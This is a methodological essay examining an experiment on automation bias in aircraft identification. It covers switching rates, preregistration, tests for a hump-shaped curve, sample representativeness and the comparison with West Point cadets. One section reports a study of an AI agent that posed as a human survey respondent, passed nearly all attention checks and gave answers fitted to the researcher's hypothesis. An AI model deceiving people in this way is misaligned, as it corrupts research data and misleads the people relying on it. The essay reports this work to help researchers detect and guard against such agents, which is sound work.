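If the switching rate was 5% when the advice agreed with a respondent's first answer, it would be 41% when the advice disagreed. If it was 23% when they agreed, the two rates would be equal, and the advice would have had no net effect on switching. Horowitz and Kahn do not report the two rates separately in their preprint. The control rounds cannot be used to estimate them, because respondents had no chance to change their answers in those rounds.

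In the later article, Kahn and colleagues give two switching rates for the same 702 young, university-educated members of the public, 23% in a table and 11.6% in the text, and do not explain the difference. The lower figure may count only changes towards the advice. If so, about half of all changes went against an adviser who had agreed with the respondent, and many of the recorded switches were noise. The original data would show whether this is right.

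The choice of rounds also affects the comparison between human and AI advice. As the previous section showed, the preprint's regression distorts this comparison by including the control rounds. The regression also appears to include a term for whether the adviser was extensively tested, which would absorb some of the distortion. Even so, if people switched equally often after human and AI advice, AI would still appear to be ahead by about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. A regression on only the 80,158 rounds with advice would show whether any real preference remains.

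### Is switching less a sign of better judgment?

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the lower switching rate among respondents with the most AI background as more appropriate reliance. We can test this by calculating what respondents stood to gain by switching less. Only two answers are possible, so when the advice contradicts a respondent's first answer, one of them must be right. Advice that is no better than a coin flip adds no information, so the first answer is right as often in these rounds as in any others. At the accuracy respondents showed in practice, someone who never switched would finish with 53% correct, compared with 50% for someone who switched whenever the advice disagreed.

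Within this narrow range, the switching rate has little effect on accuracy. The preprint's model predicts switching rates of 25% at the peak of the AI background curve and 16% at its upper end, which correspond to at most 50% and 32% of disagreements. If respondents switched regardless of the quality of the advice, those at the upper end would gain only about half a percentage point in accuracy. Respondents may switch less because they checked the advice carefully or because they clicked through without reading it, and the switching rate cannot distinguish these cases.

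It is also unclear how often respondents should have followed the algorithm, because its description contains no accuracy figure. A respondent who gave weight to its "extensive testing and training" relied on it too much given its actual accuracy, but she may have relied on it too little given what she had been told.

Better evidence of judgment would be that well-informed respondents switched more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The closest measure in the preprint's appendix is the share of switches that corrected a mistake, which reached nearly 70% in one well-informed group. But this share also depends on how often the first answer was wrong. Anna could not tell good advice from bad, yet three of her five switches (60%) corrected a mistake, because the advice was right in six of the ten disagreements. In the aircraft experiment, a group could reach 70% by switching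 blindly if 70% of its first answers were wrong. That is unlikely unless many of its members misread the guide, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would rule it out, and Horowitz and Kahn recorded everything needed to compute them.

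## What does preregistration protect against, and what does it leave open?

The invented respondent Anna had an error rate of anywhere from 10% to 67%, depending on which rounds were counted. A researcher who chooses among such measures after seeing the answers can pick the one that suits her hypothesis, and she may do so in good faith. Researchers preregister their studies to rule this out, choosing the measure before they see the answers.

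### How free choice produces false positives

By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose that the description of an adviser makes no difference to anybody. A researcher who tests for an effect once has a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result where there is no effect. If she runs five independent tests and reports whichever one "works", her chance is much higher, because all five have to come out correctly for her to avoid the mistake:

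Chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

That is nearly 23%, although her paper will still claim 5%. With 14 tests, a false positive is more likely than not.

An aircraft experiment can easily allow 14 analyses. The outcome could be any switch, a switch towards the advice, or the accuracy of the final answer. The researcher could analyse all ten rounds or only the five easier ones, keep everybody or drop people who answered suspiciously fast, and control for attitudes to AI or not. She could defend any of the resulting 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. They all use the same answers, so they are far from independent, and the true risk of a false positive is lower than the 71% that the formula gives for 24 tests. But overlapping tests still raise the risk. If she tests her data after each fifth of the sample comes in, and stops as soon as the result is significant, her false-positive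 rate is about 14%, even though each test includes all the data from the one before.

The psychologist Dana Carney has described her own experience of this. Her experiments suggested that people who adopt expansive poses feel more powerful, but several attempts to repeat them failed. Scoggins and Robertson (2023) recount in *Measuring Transparency in the Social Sciences* that her team ran participants in batches, checked the effect along the way and left out people it considered outliers. The team also reported a test with a p-value of 0.05 when a more appropriate test gave 0.052. At the time, the team saw checking the effect along the way as a way to save money.

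A researcher can also adjust the hypothesis after seeing the data. Switching might rise with people's knowledge of AI, fall with it, or rise and then fall, and there is a ready psychological explanation for each pattern. If she thinks of the Dunning-Kruger effect only after seeing switching rise and then fall, she cannot use the same data to test that explanation. Her p-value means little, because nobody knows how many other patterns she would have explained just as readily.

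Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits measured how much published survey experiments in political science leave out. They collected the questionnaires and plans of 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, 53 of which appeared in peer-reviewed political science journals, according to *Political science cherry picking* (Blattman, 2015). About 30% of the papers reported fewer experimental conditions than the questionnaire contained, roughly 60% reported fewer outcome variables, and about 80% omitted at least one condition or outcome. Some of these omissions must be innocent, since journals limit length and some questions turn out to be useless. But a reader who sees one significant outcome cannot tell how many others the researchers measured.

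### What a filed plan changes

Researchers generally file their plans on a third party's website, according to *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance. This keeps researchers from quietly revising a plan later. For the aircraft experiment, a useful plan would name the outcome, the rounds that count, the grounds for excluding people, the formula for any index and the exact regression.

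A reader of such a plan can count the tests. If it names one main test with a 5% threshold, the risk of a false positive is actually 5%. If it names five, the researchers can require a p-value below 0.01 from each, which keeps the total risk just under 5%. They can still explore the data in other ways if they label the results as exploratory. But a one-line plan to "test whether AI background affects reliance" would allow nearly all of the 24 analyses.

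The most direct evidence on whether registration reduces selective reporting also suggests that the plan's level of detail matters. Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. When researchers select significant results, the statistics bunch just past the significance threshold. Registered studies overall showed similar signs of selection to unregistered ones, but those with a complete analysis plan showed fewer. Nobody assigned these researchers to write full plans, so careful researchers may be more likely both to write them and to report their results honestly.

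Preregistered plans also let outsiders check a paper's results against what was planned. *It's Ariely time: an example of the success of preregistration* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a paper with four studies, the first of which tested several honesty pledges. The plans were on the paper's website, and the blogger found problems in the paper by comparing the first plan with the published results.

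### How common are plans, and do researchers keep to them?

Scoggins and Robertson used text analysis and machine learning to search 93,931 articles from 160 journals in political science and international relations. Only 5% of the experiments published between 2010 and 2021 were preregistered. For 2020, they could match about 11% to a registration. The share is probably higher now, because an automated search will miss some plans and the practice was growing. Still, most experimenters in the field had not been preregistering their studies when Horowitz and Kahn registered theirs in 2022.

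Many researchers depart from the plans they preregister. *Do Political Scientists Stick to Their Pre-Registration Plans?*, a recent conference paper by Plümper, compared published political science articles with their registrations. In a majority of the articles, the researchers had added, dropped or substantially rewritten hypotheses.

Willroth and Atherton (2024) list legitimate reasons to depart from a preregistered plan, including errors in data collection, requests from reviewers and better methods that appear after the filing date. They add that researchers have no standard way to report a departure or assess its effect on the results. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) reports that 83% of them supported departures that authors disclose, but they disagreed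 sharply about how far these may go. Under the American Journal of Political Science's *Pre-Analysis Plans (PAP) Policy Change* (2026), authors don't have to file a plan or follow one strictly, but the editors want them to be open about discrepancies. The editors have noticed that reviewers grow suspicious when they discover discrepancies for themselves.

Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that disclosure is not enough. A severe test is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. If a researcher may change her plan in response to the data, her real procedure includes every change she would have made if the data had looked different. Nobody can list those changes, so nobody knows her false-positive rate. Rubin concludes that the plan has not made the severity of her test any easier to judge.

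*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* partly answers Rubin's objection. It assumes that a feature of the data prompted the researcher to depart from her plan, and it corrects the estimate for the fact that she departed only because she saw that feature. This works if she correctly identifies the feature. If she can't, Rubin's objection still holds. Even then, disclosing the departure is useful because readers can ask for the result of the planned analysis and check whether it supports the same conclusion.

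### The plan behind the nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn describe their experiment as preregistered in both the preprint and the abstract published in 2024. In the preprint, they promise to link to the plan once a journal accepts the article. Web searches do not turn up the plan, though it may be in a registry or behind a link in the journal version. For now, readers cannot compare the paper with the plan and can only infer from the preprint which choices were probably made in advance.

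The random assignment and the wording of the questions must have been set before any answers were collected, because the survey could not have run without them. The hypothesis about AI background probably was too, since a footnote to that part of the argument refers readers to the preregistration. If the preregistration does contain it, Horowitz and Kahn deserve credit for predicting a hump-shaped result in advance, because a sceptic would otherwise suspect them of explaining it after the fact.

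Kahn and colleagues do not describe the West Point study as preregistered. They also hypothesise both that cadets will show more automation bias than the public and that they will show less, so any clear difference would have supported one hypothesis. Stating both doesn't raise the false-positive rate as long as the test allows for both directions, but it means that finding less automation bias among cadets did not confirm a risky prediction. Their third hypothesis, that cadets would be less averse to algorithms, could easily have failed, and the article plainly reports that it did. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the rounds analysed and the public in 45.1%.

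### Weighting the AI background index

Horowitz and Kahn weighted knowledge at one fifth because only 25 respondents got both quiz questions right, which they could not have known before the answers came in. The plan may have contained a rule, such as halving the weight of any component on which fewer than 1% of people get full marks, or they may have expected low scores after a pilot study. Neither is in the preprint, so they appear to have settled the weight after seeing the data.

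Their reason is also weaker than it appears. Respondents could earn partial credit, so a quiz that almost nobody gets fully right can still separate people who know something from people who know nothing. Among the 702 young, university-educated members of the public whom Kahn and colleagues later compared with the cadets, the standard deviation was 0.21 for knowledge scores, 0.18 for familiarity scores and 0.17 for experience scores, so knowledge distinguished these respondents at least as well as the other two components.

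In the West Point study, 33 of the 236 cadets (14%) answered both questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues again based the scoring formula on the answers, raising the weight of knowledge to one third and adding the type of degree to the experience score. They did recalculate the public's scores in the same way, so the two groups are at least comparable.

The published averages allow a rough check on how much the weights matter. The last column below applies the old weights to the new component scores:

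| Group | Experience | Familiarity | Knowledge | Index, equal thirds | Index, old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cadets | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The new weights raise the cadets' lead on the index from 0.14 to 0.16, because the cadets are furthest ahead on knowledge. The smaller gap would support the same conclusion.

The weights did not create the hump in the nine-country data either, since the separate curves for the three components, which use no weights, have the same shape. Researchers can defend a choice they made late in this way, by showing that the result doesn't depend on it.

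The choice of controls may matter more. The hump regressions control for political ideology and sentiment towards AI, and they lose a third of their rounds because of missing scores on these measures. The regressions for the other hypotheses leave out both controls and keep everybody. People who answer "don't know" to questions about AI probably often have little AI background, so excluding them is likely to thin out the lower end of the curve that the hump regressions are supposed to trace. A detailed plan would show whether Horowitz and Kahn had intended this choice of controls from the start.

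### Testing for a hump

Horowitz and Kahn's evidence for the hump is the coefficient of −1.547 on the squared index in their regression. Its standard error (the typical sampling error) is 0.653, so it is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018. If the plan named this regression as the main test, 0.018 is respectable evidence. If it was instead the best of three independent attempts, the chance of at least one result this strong would be:

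1 − (1 − 0.018)³ = 0.053

Correcting for three attempted analyses would be enough to make the result nonsignificant. In practice, alternative analyses would overlap, so the correction would be smaller, but the example shows why it matters whether the regression was preregistered.

Even with a preregistered plan, a significant squared term shows only that the relationship bends, and it can bend without turning down. Suppose that switching rises with AI background and then stays level. A quadratic curve cannot stay level, because its formula forces it down after the peak. A researcher who fits one to a plateau can therefore find a significant squared term and a convincing but false decline.

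If scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about a tenth of respondents score above 0.42, where the fitted curve peaks. The apparent decline depends on those few people and on the shape the formula imposes on everyone else's data.

In 2018 the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed a stricter method, the two-lines test. The researcher divides the scale at a breakpoint and fits a separate straight line on each side. Writing B for the background score:

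Below the breakpoint: switching = a + b × B

Above the breakpoint: switching = c + d × B

To claim a hump, she needs b to be significantly positive and d to be significantly negative. A plateau will rarely pass, because the second line will be flat. The squared term is tested on all the data together, and a steep rise on the left can make it significant almost by itself. The two-lines test requires separate evidence of a fall among people to the right of the breakpoint. A fixed procedure chooses the breakpoint, shifting it to give more data to whichever slope is harder to detect, so she cannot move it until both slopes are significant.

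Horowitz and Kahn's preprint doesn't report this test, and the result is hard to guess. On their fitted curve, switching falls by only about one percentage point between the peak and a score of 0.6, which is too little to detect reliably in a tenth of the sample. In the simple averages, however, switching peaks much earlier, near the mean score of about 0.22. A breakpoint there would put some 40% of respondents on the falling side and give the test a much better chance of detecting a decline. If the second slope were still flat or uncertain, the data would be compatible with either a plateau or a hump.

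It is unclear whether a plateau would count against the theory. The preprint's abstract describes automation bias as "leveling off" at the highest levels of background, which fits a plateau well. But under the hypothesis, people in the middle rely on AI too much and the best informed rely on it appropriately, which seems to require a fall in reliance. Naming the two-lines test in the plan would have committed the researchers to one reading.

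### What no plan can supply

Preregistering an analysis does not make it correct. Horowitz and Kahn could have registered the regression in which AI advice appears to raise switching by 4.5 points, and the control rounds would still have distorted the result. Preregistration also does not protect against invented data. Scoggins and Robertson describe a well-known 2012 psychology paper whose falsified data went undetected for nine years, and investigators needed the original data to expose it.

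The more important limit on the hump is that Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background and did not assign it. Even if the plan turned up and contained the weights, the controls and the squared term exactly as published, the hump would only be a successful prediction about which people switch. It would not show that learning about AI changes how much anyone relies on it. A software tester probably scores high on the index, but she also spends her working day looking for small discrepancies on a screen. That habit alone could make her stick to an answer she has checked, and the regressions cannot control for it because the study did not measure it.

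Readers can easily miss the contrast with the testing label because both results appear in the same table with the same asterisks. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the label at random, so the 1.7-point rise in switching can be attributed to it even without a preregistered plan. Preregistration guards against the possibility that the researchers picked this result out of many.

Horowitz and Kahn's data could narrow down the explanations. They report the hump only for AI advice, but they have slightly more rounds with advice from a human analyst. If the same curve appeared in those rounds, people's understanding of AI would be an unlikely explanation, and general attentiveness or interest in the task would be a better one. If it appeared only after AI advice, AI background would be a considerably more plausible explanation, although other differences in how people treat machines in particular could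 still account for the curve.

To test the causal claim, a researcher would have to randomly assign how much respondents learn about AI. She could give a third of them a short introduction to how such algorithms work, give another third a longer course that includes the algorithms' typical failures, and teach the rest nothing. She would preregister the prediction that the group with the short introduction will follow wrong advice most often. A course of an hour or two is a poor substitute for years of working with AI, so a null result would not rule the claim out. But if that group did follow wrong advice most often, she could conclude that the short introduction had caused it.

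## What does a large representative sample add?

An experiment that taught some people about AI and not others would need many respondents, because effects on reliance can be small. In the nine-country study, respondents switched more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but by less than two percentage points. In a small sample, chance can easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Making the sample representative addresses a different problem, that the people who take part may not resemble the population the researcher wants to describe.

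### How precise is the 23%?

Respondents in the nine countries switched in 23% of 80,158 rounds with advice. If every round had come from a different person, the standard error would be:

Standard error = √(0.23 × 0.77 / 80,158) = 0.0015

That is 0.15 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 22.7% to 23.3%. But only 9,016 people supplied these answers, about 8.9 each. Someone who switches in one round is more likely to switch in the next, so her ninth answer adds less information than the first answer of somebody new. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

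Design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between two answers from the same person

Suppose the correlation is 0.2, roughly what the standard errors in Horowitz and Kahn's regressions imply. The design effect is then 1 + 7.9 × 0.2 = 2.58, so the 80,158 answers contain about as much information as 31,000 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.58, to 0.24 points, and the interval becomes 22.5% to 23.5%. Even if each person did the same thing in every round (a correlation of 1), the standard error would be only 0.44 points.

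Repeated answers from the same person reduce precision less when researchers compare two descriptions of the adviser. Most respondents saw both descriptions, so someone who frequently switches does so under both, and that habit largely cancels out. Horowitz and Kahn report a standard error of 0.4 points for the effect of the testing label on switching after AI advice, about what the simple formula would give. The estimated effect is 1.7 points, more than four standard errors from zero.

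An effect of this size is easy to miss in a smaller sample. Kahn and colleagues compared 702 members of the public with the cadets. The public's switching rate was 11.7% with a well-tested adviser and 11.4% with one still in training. They interpret this as relative insensitivity to the label. But if these rates cover all 6,254 rounds with advice, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, so these respondents may have been just as sensitive as everyone else.

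Splitting the full sample by country also reduces precision. Each country has about 4,400 rounds with AI advice, so the standard error of the label's effect in each country is about 1.3 points. A true effect of 1.7 points would be statistically significant in only about a quarter of samples that small. The study can therefore show that the label works on average across the nine countries, but not which countries it works in.

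### Ten airplanes and one task

Recruiting more respondents makes the estimate more precise only for the airplanes they saw. Suppose that an experiment uses ten pictures and that the switching rate varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 10 points, because some wings are easier to recognise than others. A researcher who wants to know the switching rate for such pictures in general has a sample of only ten, which contributes a standard error of its own:

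10 points / √10 = 3.2 points

The 3.2 points are 13 times the 0.24 points that come from sampling people. If she recruited 90,000 respondents instead of 9,000, the 0.24 would fall to 0.08, but the 3.2 would not change. She would need more pictures to reduce it.

Comparisons between advisers are affected less if every picture appears equally often with every adviser, because a hard picture then raises switching for all of them. The comparison can still be distorted if the label matters more for some pictures than for others, for example when something covers the wing tip and respondents have less information.

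The researcher cannot do this calculation for tasks, because a single task doesn't show how much tasks differ. Reading an X-ray or judging whether a defendant will reoffend differs from matching three shapes to a guide in many ways, including how easily people can check the advice and how much time they have to check it.

### Who joins a survey panel?

A sample can match the population on age and sex whether its members were chosen at random or volunteered. Researchers recruit a probability-based panel by drawing people at random from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses, and inviting them to join. People volunteer for an opt-in panel, usually by signing up on a website, and the survey firm then selects or weights them to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region.

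Horowitz and Kahn call the samples representative in their preprint but do not say how the firms recruited them. YouGov and Delta Poll normally use opt-in panels, so the nine-country study almost certainly used matched opt-in samples.

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, recruited participants from a probability-based panel, the Understanding America Study. In their preregistered experiment, people read about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating that either did or did not involve AI. They trusted the AI advances less, although the gap was smallest in medicine. Of the 2,143 invited panel members, 1,501 (70%) completed the survey. That rate excludes people who had declined to join the panel, so random recruitment does not guarantee a perfectly representative sample.

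Matching corrects only for the characteristics that the firm matches on. Suppose that 40% of a population is comfortable with technology and switches in 20% of rounds, while the other 60% switches in 26%. The population's switching rate is 23.6%. If the comfortable group makes up 60% of an online panel, the panel's rate is 22.4%, even if its ages and sexes match the population exactly. This error of 1.2 points is five times the standard error calculated above, and a larger sample from the same panel would not remove it. But if both groups respond equally to the testing label, the panel can still be used to estimate the label's effect correctly.

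### Do effects carry across samples and countries?

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) tested whether different groups respond equally to experimental treatments. They took 27 experiments, mostly from outside international relations, that had originally used nationally representative samples, and repeated them on online convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. The effects corresponded closely to the originals. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, take this as evidence that many treatments affect different kinds of people in similar ways.

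They then tested whether the same holds across countries. Their review of leading journals had found 369 experimental studies in international relations, nearly 60% of which used American participants. In early 2023 they ran a preregistered study that repeated four well-known American experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They recruited about 3,000 attentive respondents per country through Cint, a commercial supplier of online samples.

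| Experiment | Finding it tests | Countries that passed | Size compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience costs | Leaders lose support if they make a threat and back down | 7 of 7 | About half |
| Democratic peace | People are less willing to attack a democracy | 5 of 7 | About half |
| International law | Support for torture falls when people learn that it breaks international law | 5 of 7 | Similar |
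| Foreign investment | People resist investment from countries that restrict their own country's firms | 7 of 7 | About two thirds |

The third column uses a strict test that adjusts for the number of countries. By the ordinary standard, 25 of the 28 results were significant in the predicted direction and the other three were not significant. The prediction failed most clearly in India, where respondents were about as willing to attack a democracy as a non-democracy. Support for democratic norms was lowest in the Indian sample, and Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest that India's conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for parts of its history, may also have contributed.

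This is good evidence that a simple effect often has the same direction in other democracies. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since two of the four pooled effects were about half as large as the originals and the study was not designed to detect differences in effect size between countries. It also provides no evidence about China or Russia, which are in the nine-country study.

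Another experiment by the same researchers, on how people judge a leader who acts belligerently instead of staying out of a conflict, gave a very different result. Belligerence raised approval in three countries, lowered it in two and had no clear effect in the other two, because hawkish people reward it and others punish it. The pooled effect was close to zero, although many individuals reacted strongly.

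The testing label probably resembles the simpler experiments, because learning that an adviser had been well tested is unlikely to make anyone follow it less. Replacing a human adviser with an algorithm may be more like the experiment on belligerence. Some people prefer advice from machines and others distrust it, so the average depends on how many of each a sample contains. Respondents could have preferences in both directions even if the average showed none.

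### Why an average effect leaves the level open

Suppose a label raises the rate of switching to an AI's advice from 15% to 17% in one country and from 40% to 42% in another. The effect is two percentage points in both, but people in the second country rely on the advice more than twice as much. Estimating how often people will accept wrong advice requires knowing this level of reliance, which studies that compare only effects do not provide.

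A national average is also nearly blind to small groups. If one adult in 1,000 worked with such a system, a sample of 9,016 would include about nine of them. Suppose that the label lowered switching among these nine by 10 points and raised it by 1.7 points among everyone else. The overall effect would be:

0.999 × 1.7 − 0.001 × 10 = 1.69 points

The result would be practically the same as if the nine had behaved like everyone else.

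Similar effects across the groups in a sample do not show that trained operators would respond the same way. To extend their results to other democracies, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues must assume that the effects there lie within the range they observed. They made this assumption more plausible by choosing countries that differed widely in military spending, years of democracy and human rights treaties. A sample of the public varies widely in age and education but hardly at all in training on air-defence systems, so trained operators may fall outside its range.

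### Respondents who are not paying attention

Some people click through surveys without reading them. If a fifth of respondents in the aircraft task chose both answers at random, they would switch half the time, whatever the advice, and so account for 10 of the 23 percentage points of switching. The attentive respondents would account for the other 13 points, so they would switch in 13 / 0.8 = 16% of rounds. The label has no effect on people who don't read it, so a measured effect of 1.7 points would mean an effect of 1.7 / 0.8 = 2.1 points among the attentive.

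Other careless respondents may press the same button every time. Because they never switch, they lower the switching rate. Inattention of either kind dilutes the label's effect, but it could raise or lower the measured level of reliance.

The near-chance practice scores in the nine countries could mean that participants weren't paying attention or that the task was hard. The West Point cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so the task can be done, at least by people like them.

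Researchers try to catch inattentive respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Abbey and Meloy compared three kinds of check in 2017 and found that combining them caught more inattentive people. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues put checks at the start of their survey and let only attentive respondents continue.

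Automation bias is partly a failure to check, and people who skim a survey may also be the ones who accept advice without looking at the airplane again. A study that excludes them may therefore underestimate automation bias in a workforce that includes careless people. But if the researcher keeps them, she cannot tell whether they were careless about the advice or only about the survey.

### AI agents that take surveys

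Researchers who use attention checks assume that the respondent is human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to show that this assumption is no longer safe. The agent reads each page of a survey, gets an answer from a language model and enters it. For most tests, Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini. A prompt of about 500 words told it to answer as a person of a given age, education, income and home state. The agent remembers its earlier answers, pauses as if to read, moves the mouse and makes typing errors.

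The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. In one check, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also adjusted how much it seemed to know to fit its invented identity. When posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, it named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, compared with 30% when posing as someone without a high-school diploma. Westwood reports that it could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

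The experiment shows what an agent can do, but Westwood acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of how often people use one. The available figures mostly concern milder behaviour, such as using AI for open-ended questions. A person who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph may still have answered the multiple-choice questions herself. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from the recruitment platform Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with such a question.

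Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the threat and conflate distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and they published it themselves. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis, which concluded that chatbots were not yet doing so. Both teams include people who work for or have advised Prolific, which has an interest in the answer. But an outside researcher called the second analysis rigorous, while warning that coordinated human fraud was a broader problem. Leib Litman makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He found that apparent bots were often people abroad with little English who took surveys for money.

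The nine-country survey dates from 2022, before agents of this kind were readily available, so they are unlikely to have affected it. Anyone repeating it online today would need to guard against them. One defence is to select the participants before the survey begins. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that the danger is much greater when an AI can opt into a sample than when researchers have already identified the participant, and that face-to-face surveys almost eliminate it. A probability-based panel therefore has an advantage that mattered less in 2022, although an invited member could still have an AI complete the survey.

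Another defence is to look for traces of AI in the answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) describes detectors that score either a single written answer or all of a respondent's answers together. The second kind can use patterns across answers, such as how much their length varies. Neither would help much with the aircraft task, which produces no text to analyse.

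### Why reliance studies have more to lose

An AI agent that passes as a participant adds a false opinion to a survey about taxes, but in an experiment on reliance it replaces the behaviour under study. The researcher wants to know how people treat an algorithm's advice, and the agent's answers show how an AI treats advice that supposedly comes from an algorithm.

People who delegate a survey to AI may be unusually reliant on AI. Suppose that 10% of a sample delegates, and that these people would switch in 40% of rounds if they answered for themselves, compared with 20% for everyone else. The true average would then be 22%. A researcher who detects and removes all of them gets 20%. If she fails to detect them and their agents never switch, she gets 18%. Even perfect detection leaves her estimate biased, because the people she removes would have switched more often than the rest.

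Agents could also create an effect where none exists. It is easy to guess why an experiment describes one adviser as extensively tested and another as still in training. Agents that accepted all contrary advice from the first adviser and none from the second would switch answers in about 50% of rounds with the first and 0% with the second, because the advice contradicts the initial answer about half the time. If such agents made up 3.4% of the sample, they would produce a difference of 0.034 × 50 = 1.7 percentage points, the whole effect that Horowitz and Kahn found. A larger sample with the same share of agents would make the false result look more certain.

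### Can language models replace the respondents?

Some researchers openly use simulated respondents as a cheap substitute for people. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether this works for measuring reliance. Their human data came from Rel-A.I., an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to use the complete answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the agent sounded very sure, fairly sure or unsure, so there were 15 reliance rates to compare, one for each combination of subject and confidence level.

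Wang and Hu gave the same choice to several openly available language models. In the comparison that balanced the order of the two options, Mistral Small came closest to the human reliance rates, differing from them by an average of 22.5 percentage points. When the agent sounded very sure about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time and Mistral Small did so 43.2% of the time.

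Predicting how reliance differs between subjects is a separate test from predicting its level. Mistral Small's average error on these differences was 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new human participants would give an error of about 3.5 points. They estimate that assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6 points, so a researcher would have done better to ignore the subject than to use the model's predictions. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 conditions much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.87), but its predicted rates were off by an average of 30.9 points.

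Giving the models varied personalities did not solve the problem. For Phi 3.5 mini, it reduced the average error in the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. Reliance also varied widely between models. With the standard prompt, the smallest model never relied on the agent, while Phi 3.5 mini did so in at least 66% of cases in every condition. If agents entered a reliance study unnoticed, the direction of the error would depend on which model they used.

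The test covers one small experiment, and Wang and Hu had its published averages but not the individual answers. The largest model they tried had 72 billion parameters, and they included none of the leading commercial systems. One of those may come closer to human behaviour, but a researcher would have to give people the same task to establish this.

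## Can members of the public stand in for trained operators?

Wang and Hu's language models were poor substitutes for human respondents. The nine-country survey uses substitutes too, with members of the public answering in place of the operators who would identify aircraft on duty.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is often a good proxy for elites and that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. They also claim that experts' decisions are generally little better than the public's, citing Philip Tetlock's work on political judgment, among others. But Tetlock studied people who forecast political events and often waited years to learn whether they were right. An operator in a simulator can find out within seconds, so she has a much better chance of becoming good at her task. Horowitz and Kahn also consider it an advantage that members of the public are not "biased by prior training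 that experts might have". That makes sense in a study of how people in general treat AI, but anyone who wants to predict what operators will do needs to measure the effects of that training too.

### How similar are elites and the public?

The best evidence for using the public in place of trained operators comes from a 2022 article by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. He collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens, and compared each treatment's effect in the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed his data in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They report that only 19 of the 162 comparisons (11.7%) showed a significant difference after Kertzer corrected for the number of tests, and that this result survived many robustness tests.

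Kertzer also found that elites and citizens hold similar attitudes to foreign policy after accounting for demographics. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many gaps in political attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. If elites are older and more educated than the public, for example, they may think like other older, educated people. Researchers could then approximate elites by picking members of the public with the same characteristics.

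However, the 143 comparisons without a significant difference do not show 143 equal effects. Suppose that 200 elites and 1,000 citizens take part in an experiment, half of each group reads each version, and about half of all respondents say yes. The standard error of the effect is about 7.1 percentage points among the elites and 3.2 among the citizens, so for the difference between the two effects it is:

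√(7.1² + 3.2²) = 7.8 points

The estimated effects would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A true difference of 10 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

Kertzer's elites also have a different kind of expertise from trained operators. A politician answering a question about sanctions has opinions and experience, but has not practiced the answer hundreds of times with an instructor correcting her. In addition, Kertzer compared the effects of treatments, which does not establish how much either group would rely on AI.

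### The cadet study

Kahn and colleagues tested more directly whether the public can stand in for trained operators by giving the aircraft task to future officers. In May 2025, the director of West Point's introductory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for completing the survey. Of these, 236 (44.6%) completed it, taking a median of 12 minutes. All cadets must take the course, so the sample was not limited to engineers or students of politics, but those who volunteered may differ from those who did not.

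For comparison, the researchers selected respondents from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. That left 702 people from the nine countries. The two groups had similar average ages (22.8 for the cadets and 22.1 for the public sample), but women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample. Of the cadets, 59% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public sample.

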